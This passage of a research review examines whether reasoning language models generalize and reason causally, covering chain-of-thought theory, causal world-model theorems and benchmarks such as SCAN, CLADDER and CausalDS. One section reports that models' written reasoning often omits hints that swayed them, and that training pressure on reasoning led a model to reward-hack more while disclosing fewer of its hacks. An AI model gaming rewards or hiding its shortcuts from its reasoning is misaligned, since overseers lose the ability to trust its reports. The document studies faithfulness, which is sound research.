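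Prystawski and colleagues proved that intermediate steps reduce this kind of error in a chain of any length. The proof is for an ideal learner that sees only neighboring pairs of variables and whose training also pulls it toward uniform guessing. Its estimate for neighbors mixes the true probability with a uniform guess, and its estimate for variables it has never seen together is just the uniform guess. Reasoning through the neighbors in between keeps some of the true probability, though less with every link. If each link gives the true probability a weight of 0.9, the error is 19% of the direct guess's error after two links and 65% after ten. The proof needs a symmetry condition on the probabilities that the example above doesn't meet, but the 0.73 doesn't depend on the proof.

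Prystawski and colleagues generated ten artificial worlds, each with 100 variables and 100 direct links between them. They trained a small transformer from scratch on a million samples from each world. Each sample contained a randomly chosen variable and its neighbors within a few links, minus about a fifth of them. In each world, they also chose 25 pairs of variables that were strongly related but not directly linked, and never included both variables from a pair in the same sample. They then gave the model one variable from a pair and asked for the probability of the other.

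The models were significantly more accurate when they first wrote values for intermediate variables. They did about as well choosing the variables themselves as using the ideal ones the researchers supplied, but irrelevant variables didn't help. A single attempt was unreliable, as in the worked example. With only one or two samples of the intermediate values, the models did worse than when they answered directly. The researchers averaged over ten samples.

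Two control conditions tested whether the benefit of written steps depended on local structure. Writing steps gave no substantial benefit when samples showed nearly all the variables at once. It also didn't make up for samples that used neighborhoods from a different world, so that variables appearing together often had little influence on each other. With the right neighborhoods, the steps that models chose captured all the influence between the two test variables 70% of the time, against 34% with the wrong ones. A model that saw all the variables, including the test pairs together, needed about 650 million training tokens to match the accuracy that local data and written steps had reached after about 200 million.

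These artificial worlds fit Bengio's sparse factor graph, since each variable depends directly on only one other on average. But nobody built the graph into the transformer, and sparsity alone did not make reasoning useful. Reasoning didn't help when training samples from the same worlds showed nearly every variable. The samples had to show small groups of variables that matched the world's structure. Bengio wanted a small workspace inside the network to impose such groupings, but here the training data supplied them. The result fits his assumption about the world but weakens the case for building a bottleneck into the network. It is less certain that the result carries over to ordinary text. Prystawski and colleagues point out that documents usually cover a few closely connected topics, but they tested only simple worlds whose variables were zeros or ones.

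### What a robust agent has to know

Bengio's fourth claim is that a system needs causal structure to generalize out-of-distribution. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked whether an agent must learn a causal model to do this or other inductive biases could be enough. They use "causal model" to mean a diagram of which variables directly affect which, with the probabilities needed to calculate the result of any intervention.

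Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes one decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the state of its environment. The agent's regret is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible. Someone intervenes on the environment and tells the agent what they did, and the agent has to choose well without further training. Richens and Everitt proved that if the regret is zero for every mixture of interventions on single variables, an observer can use the agent's choices alone to reconstruct the causal model of everything that influences the payoff. If the regret is small, the observer gets an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to the regret.

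A bet on umbrellas illustrates the proof. An agent earns a point for guessing correctly whether a passer-by is carrying an umbrella. Someone makes it rain with probability $q$ and otherwise confiscates all the umbrellas, and the agent knows $q$. If $p$ is the chance that a person carries an umbrella in this rain, the chance of seeing one is $qp$, and the agent should guess "umbrella" only when $qp$ is above one half. An observer who sees the agent switch its guess at $q=0.625$ can infer that $p=0.5/0.625=0.8$. A similar test in dry weather gives the chance of an umbrella without rain, and if the two chances differ, rain influences whether people carry umbrellas. The general proof repeats the test for one variable at a time while interventions hold the others fixed.

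The theorem supports the part of Bengio's fourth claim that says agents need causal knowledge, because an agent without it must fail under some interventions. It does not support the part that says causal structure must be built into the network or the training objective, because the theorem holds for any architecture and training method. The model that the observer reconstructs summarizes the agent's behavior and need not correspond to a diagram anywhere in the network.

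But the theorem applies only to an agent that does well under interventions on every relevant variable, and nobody has shown that a reasoning model does. It therefore doesn't imply that R1 has a causal model of anything in particular. The theorem also requires that the agent's decision leave the rest of the environment unchanged, which suits prediction better than action, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend beyond such cases.

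The theorem supports Bengio in one respect, because it implies that no training method can produce a robust agent from data that leaves the direction of causation undecided. Data from a single setting usually does leave it undecided. Bengio's 2019 method inferred the direction from how quickly a model adapted after a change. A language model could get some of this information without a special objective, from text in which people describe what happened when they intervened.

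Later theorems cover agents that act on their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that pursue sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals and succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. From such an agent's choices, an observer can estimate the probability $P$ that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

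$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 0.105 when $n=51$ and 0.033 when $n=501$. An agent that can handle longer plans must therefore have a more accurate model of its world, even if it often fails, while an agent that pursues only immediate results need not have a model.

Both proofs assume that the agent does well on every task in a large family. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only good average performance and allows the agent to choose at random. He also proved that an agent that can't observe the whole state of its environment needs a memory that works like a set of beliefs about what is hidden. Even for an agent with perfect scores, the causal knowledge covers what follows from each action but generally not what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on the same occasion.

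Nayebi also proved that tasks made up of separate blocks favor modularity in the information an agent keeps. For Bengio's third claim, this suggests that the right tasks could produce some modularity without anyone designing it, but it doesn't mean that a network must contain the separate modules he proposed. Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

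### Steps that work but don't explain

A chain of thought can help a model compute an answer without accurately describing the computation. In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, the tokens only have to carry information from one step to the next, and they can use any encoding. In the experiment by Prystawski and colleagues, the models had to write useful values but didn't have to give reasons for their answers.

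Researchers test whether written reasoning is faithful by giving a model a question with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model gives that answer only with the hint, the hint influenced it, and a faithful account would mention the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that when Anthropic tested reasoning models in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the models acknowledged the influence of some types of hint as little as 25% of the time. The same paper reports a keyword analysis in which the reasoning acknowledged hints 87.5% of the time and the final answers only 28.6%, so the reasoning was more revealing. But the 87.5% figure doesn't measure honesty, because a keyword search can't distinguish relying on a hint from mentioning it only to dismiss it.

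Reasoning models may still improve on their predecessors. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models, including R1, were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, although the comparison used only hints that encourage a model to agree with the user. A separate problem is that some written steps don't contribute to the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites research on models' internal activity, which found that they sometimes settle on an answer early and keep writing as if they were still deciding.

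Training can also make reasoning less faithful. Google analyzed a small existing run, not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that terms related to reward hacking (earning a reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended) became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning made the model mention fewer of its hacks. R1-Zero's reward put no such pressure on the reasoning, but it didn't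 reward accurate reasoning either, which is in line with Bengio's 2026 complaint.

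## What controlled tests show about recombination and cause and effect

In his keynote, Bengio called deep learning "not very successful" at systematic generalization, and results on a standard test, SCAN, supported this. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). A network has to translate commands into actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, 2025). SCAN's 20,910 commands use only 13 words.

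The difficulty depends on which commands the researchers hold back for the test. When Lake and Baroni held back a random selection, recurrent networks got 99.8% right. That test is easy because the simple commands inside a longer one usually appear elsewhere in the training data. The networks mostly failed when the test required real recombination. When the training data included "jump" only by itself, along with commands such as "walk twice", the best network got 1.2% of the new combinations with "jump" right. After training on sequences of up to 22 actions, the best network got 20.8% of the longer sequences right.

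Four years later, Denny Zhou and colleagues almost solved the test with longer sequences by using a prompt they described in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). The model first breaks a command into simpler ones, such as "jump opposite left", "walk" and "walk thrice". It then translates them from simple to complex, and can look back at its earlier answers. With 14 worked examples, a version of GPT-3 reached 99.7%. With an ordinary chain of thought it reached 16.2%, no better than without written steps.

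So a transformer could recombine familiar parts without special modules once it broke the problem up in the right way, though people had written the examples that showed it how. SCAN is also weak evidence about what goes on inside a network. Vegner and colleagues distinguish systematic behavior from systematic internal representations, and cite an argument that simple modeling tricks are enough for a good score.

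### What reinforcement learning adds

Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, tested whether the reinforcement learning algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1 improves recombination. They used SCAN and three benchmarks (COGS, GeoQuery and CFQ) in which a model translates English, such as "What states border Texas?", into logical formulas or database queries. They first trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion) to imitate correct outputs (supervised fine-tuning), then used reinforcement learning to reward outputs that matched the correct one exactly.

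| Test (accuracy in %) | Llama, fine-tuning | Llama, reinforcement learning | Qwen, fine-tuning | Qwen, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer sequences | 11.9 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 22.7 |
| SCAN, new uses of "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| GeoQuery, new templates | 50.4 | 52.5 | 73.7 | 75.3 |
| GeoQuery, longer queries | 43.2 | 45.9 | 28.2 | 32.1 |
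| CFQ, average of three splits | 81.1 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 80.5 |

Reinforcement learning raised scores on every test by 1.1 to 6.6 points, but both models still failed on most of the longer SCAN sequences. Fu and Liu also tried a reward that gave partial credit for using the right parts and for combining parts in the right pattern. This reward raised Llama's score on those sequences to 23.4% but made little consistent difference elsewhere.

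Reinforcement learning mostly improved how Llama chose among answers it could already produce. With ten attempts at each of the longer sequences, Llama produced at least one correct answer about 23.8% of the time, both after fine-tuning alone and after reinforcement learning with the simple reward. However, Fu and Liu describe no chain of thought, so their results don't show what a reasoning model would do. The contrast with Zhou's 99.7% suggests that breaking a problem up in writing matters more for recombination than the training algorithm does, although the two experiments used different models.

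### Modules that training fails to find

Bengio's group tested his third claim more directly. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022), Sarthak Mittal, Bengio and Guillaume Lajoie generated artificial data from known rules, so they knew the ideal arrangement was one module for each rule. In one network, they assigned a module to each rule by hand. A second network chose a module using only the information that identified the rule. A third had to learn both the assignment and the task from the whole input, as modular networks normally do.

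Correct specialization helped, and it helped more as the number of rules grew. But with ordinary training, the modules specialized poorly and some went largely unused. Both problems became worse with more rules.

The result supports Bengio's view that the right modules are useful, but it weakens the case for building them in and leaving the rest to training. When Mittal and colleagues activated modules at random, every module stayed in use but none specialized. So balancing the load among a model's experts, as DeepSeek does, doesn't by itself turn them into modules in Bengio's sense.

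### Written steps outside the training data

A sceptical explanation of chain of thought is that models reproduce patterns of reasoning from their training data. To test this, Zhao and colleagues, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), trained small language models from scratch in an artificial environment, where they controlled what the models had seen. They then varied the task, length and format of the problems. Chain of thought worked on problems like those in training but broke down on problems that differed from them. Zhao and colleagues describe chain of thought as an inductive bias that the model learns from its data, whereas Bengio had wanted researchers to supply the missing inductive biases.

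The experiment shows that written steps don't automatically produce general reasoning, and the SCAN results on longer sequences point the same way. But almost any change to a problem takes a small model with narrow training data outside its training distribution, while a large model has seen so many tasks and formats that nobody can say where its distribution ends. PaLM, for example, handled four-word names after seeing examples with two. The finding is a reason to expect that a large model may fail on an unfamiliar variant of a problem it can solve, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

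### High scores and shortcuts on CLADDER

Results from tests of causal reasoning conflict much more. The best-known test is CLADDER, a program that Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023 to generate yes-or-no questions from causal graphs. Its questions cover associations (what goes with what), interventions and counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise).

*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2026) gives an example in which talent and effort both affect admission to elite institutions, and the two have a correlation of −0.66 among admitted students. Talent does not affect effort in this example. Selection alone can produce the correlation, because a student with less talent needs more effort to get in.

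GPT-4 scored 70.4% on CLADDER in 2023. On the full set of 10,112 questions, Vamosi measured 84.2% for Qwen3, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and 78.0% for a model of the same size trained on R1's outputs. The best recent models regularly exceed 90%. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 94.7% with reasoning set to medium.

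Clarke and colleagues doubt that such scores reflect causal reasoning. They trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on surface features such as question length, certain words and the order of the probabilities, and it reached 87%. Many questions about the effect of an intervention can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question is about an increase or a decrease. For questions like the one about talent, the forest reached 100%, because the answer is always no to "does it affect" and yes to "does it not affect".

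Clarke and colleagues also deleted information that a causal calculation needs. Five frontier models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points without the background conditions and the causal graph. When the researchers instead removed some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Tiny changes could matter more. For example, GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but almost never after the researchers cut "hard" from "hard-working". They conclude that the models most likely learned the generator's patterns from the many public copies of CLADDER data.

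That explanation is plausible, but some of their own results fit it poorly. On questions about the talent problem's type, where the pattern is simplest, GPT-5.2 scored only 58.6% with reasoning, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.7%. A model that had absorbed the generator's patterns should have found these questions easy. On one type of counterfactual question, the random forest scored 48.6%, no better than chance, so its surface features can't explain how GPT-5.5 scored 70.1% without reasoning and 94.0% with it.

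The deletion test also doesn't show how a model answers the complete questions. If the graph is missing, a sensible guess is that the probabilities reflect a direct effect, and in CLADDER that guess is often right. A model that uses the graph when it's available could therefore still score well without it. The test does show that a high score on CLADDER doesn't require the graph, which is a serious fault in the benchmark.

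### A second benchmark with its own shortcut

Clarke and colleagues used CounterBench (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,200 counterfactual questions, to test whether the ability carries over. The questions use invented words so that models can't rely on what they know about the world. In one question, Nuv causes Druk, and the absence of Druk causes Plog, which leads through three further events to Wrox. The model has to say whether Wrox would occur without Nuv. The correct answer is yes, because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs and leads to Wrox. Two doctoral students who specialized in causal inference answered 97.75% of a sample correctly.

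The frontier models in the audit scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where chance is 50%. Reasoning at medium effort made no difference for the two models that had it switched on, GPT-5.5 (50.3%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (52.1%). All the commercial models had to answer in one word.

These scores are hard to reconcile with the original experiment, in which the much older GPT-4o scored 52.8% with a plain prompt, 75.8% when prompted to reason causally step by step, and 89.4% with a more detailed procedure. The procedure included a worked example and instructions to turn each causal statement into a logical rule, work forward from the imagined change and check the result. It seems unlikely that GPT-5.6 Sol lacks an ability that GPT-4o had. The prompt may have affected how the newer models interpreted the questions, or whether they worked through them. A model also scores exactly 50% if it always gives the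 same answer, as GPT-4o mini did on four of the five question types with the plain prompt.

The random forest reached 79.1% on CounterBench, so surface features predict most of the answers there too, despite the invented words and the even split between yes and no. A score of 80% would therefore not be good evidence of causal reasoning. Small open models that Clarke and colleagues had trained on CLADDER also beat the frontier models, scoring 59.2% to 71.5%. If the frontier models had learned CLADDER's shortcuts in the same way, those shortcuts should have helped them on CounterBench as well. Their low scores are evidence against broad causal competence under that prompt, but also against the audit's explanation of their high scores on CLADDER.

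### Does a model need causal training?

R1 is useful here because its published reward contained nothing about cause and effect. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) tested it on Corr2Cause, where a model is told which variables are correlated or independent and decides whether a causal claim must follow. The main measure is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both false alarms and missed cases. R1 scored 64.6 and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66.3, compared with 29.1 for GPT-4 in the original benchmark.

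Part of the gap may come from the prompt, which set out the steps of a standard algorithm for causal discovery. When Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar gave each of the four stages its own prompt, the scores rose to 79.8 for R1 and 83.8 for o3-mini. As with SCAN, a person decided how to divide the problem. Still, R1's result shows that a model can become fairly good at inferring causes from stated facts without a causal training objective.

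Practice on causal questions can raise scores much further. In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) used R1's algorithm to train a 14-billion-parameter model on 3,500 generated questions. The model scored 93.5% on CaLM, a test of causal calculations, while OpenAI's o3 scored 55.4%. But the researchers had copied CaLM's method of generating questions, so their model had practiced on very similar ones. On reworded questions, their two best training methods averaged 85.7%.

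Their sample question gives another reason for caution. The probability of a high value for "appearance" is 0.4358 when traffic congestion is low and 0.0511 when it is high. The question is whether a high value would have been more likely if congestion had been high instead of low. Based on these numbers, the answer should be no, but the answer key has yes because it subtracts the probabilities in the opposite order. A model trained on such keys learns this convention. If CaLM also follows it, a model that reasons correctly is marked wrong, which may help explain why o3 scored only 30.0% on questions of this type.

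### New problems, with data and code

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) generates new questions instead of reusing old ones. Each problem starts from a hidden causal model. A language model turns the causal model's graph into a story, separate checks compare the story with the graph, and a program generates a table of data. The AI agent receives the story and the data and can write and run code, but it has no access to the internet or the answers. If the answer can't be determined, the agent should abstain.

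In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability, which nobody has measured, affects both irrigation and erosion. The subsidy affects erosion only through irrigation, which makes it what statisticians call an instrument. An instrument can help estimate an effect under further assumptions, but the causal graph alone doesn't determine the average effect of irrigation. The most common reasoning error in CausalDS was claiming that an effect could be determined when it couldn't, usually on the basis of an instrument.

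On an exam designed to resemble real research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% of the yes-or-no and abstention tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 81.4%, GPT-5.5 81.0%, and the weakest of the twelve models 59.2%. Each model attempted these tasks three times, but there were only 34 of them, so Astra's lead over Opus 4.8 amounts to about five tasks. On a harder exam with 97 such tasks, Astra passed 90.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 85.4%, which makes it less likely that Astra's result on the first exam was luck.

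Every model read the causal graph from the story easily, and on the first exam they recovered it perfectly in 606 of 612 attempts. They differed in how well they judged whether the graph allowed an answer. Some models that got almost every answerable question right abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. Astra came fourth overall on the harder exam, mainly because the ranges it gave for its numerical estimates were less reliable than the estimates themselves.

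CausalDS is better evidence of causal reasoning than CLADDER, because the models could not have trained on its problems and had to recognize when no answer was possible. But its scores mix a model's reasoning with its skill with statistical software, and its rankings include no simple classifier that would reveal shortcuts. Later models may also be able to train on its problems, since Leban and colleagues have published the generator and the answers to the first exam. CLADDER requires no coding, and its thousands of questions allow it to measure small differences precisely, but a high score doesn't show where the ability came from.

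Both tests also describe the causal structure in words, so a model can pass by using causal knowledge it has just read, without having learned how causes work in a new environment. Neither test checks whether an agent keeps choosing well after someone intervenes, an ability that Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes.

Open-ended questions remain harder. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) evaluates six models, not including GPT-6 Astra, on long written answers about the consequences of an imagined change. GPT-5.5 scored highest with 64.62, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11. The models did better in science and technology, where the mechanisms are more stable, than in other fields.
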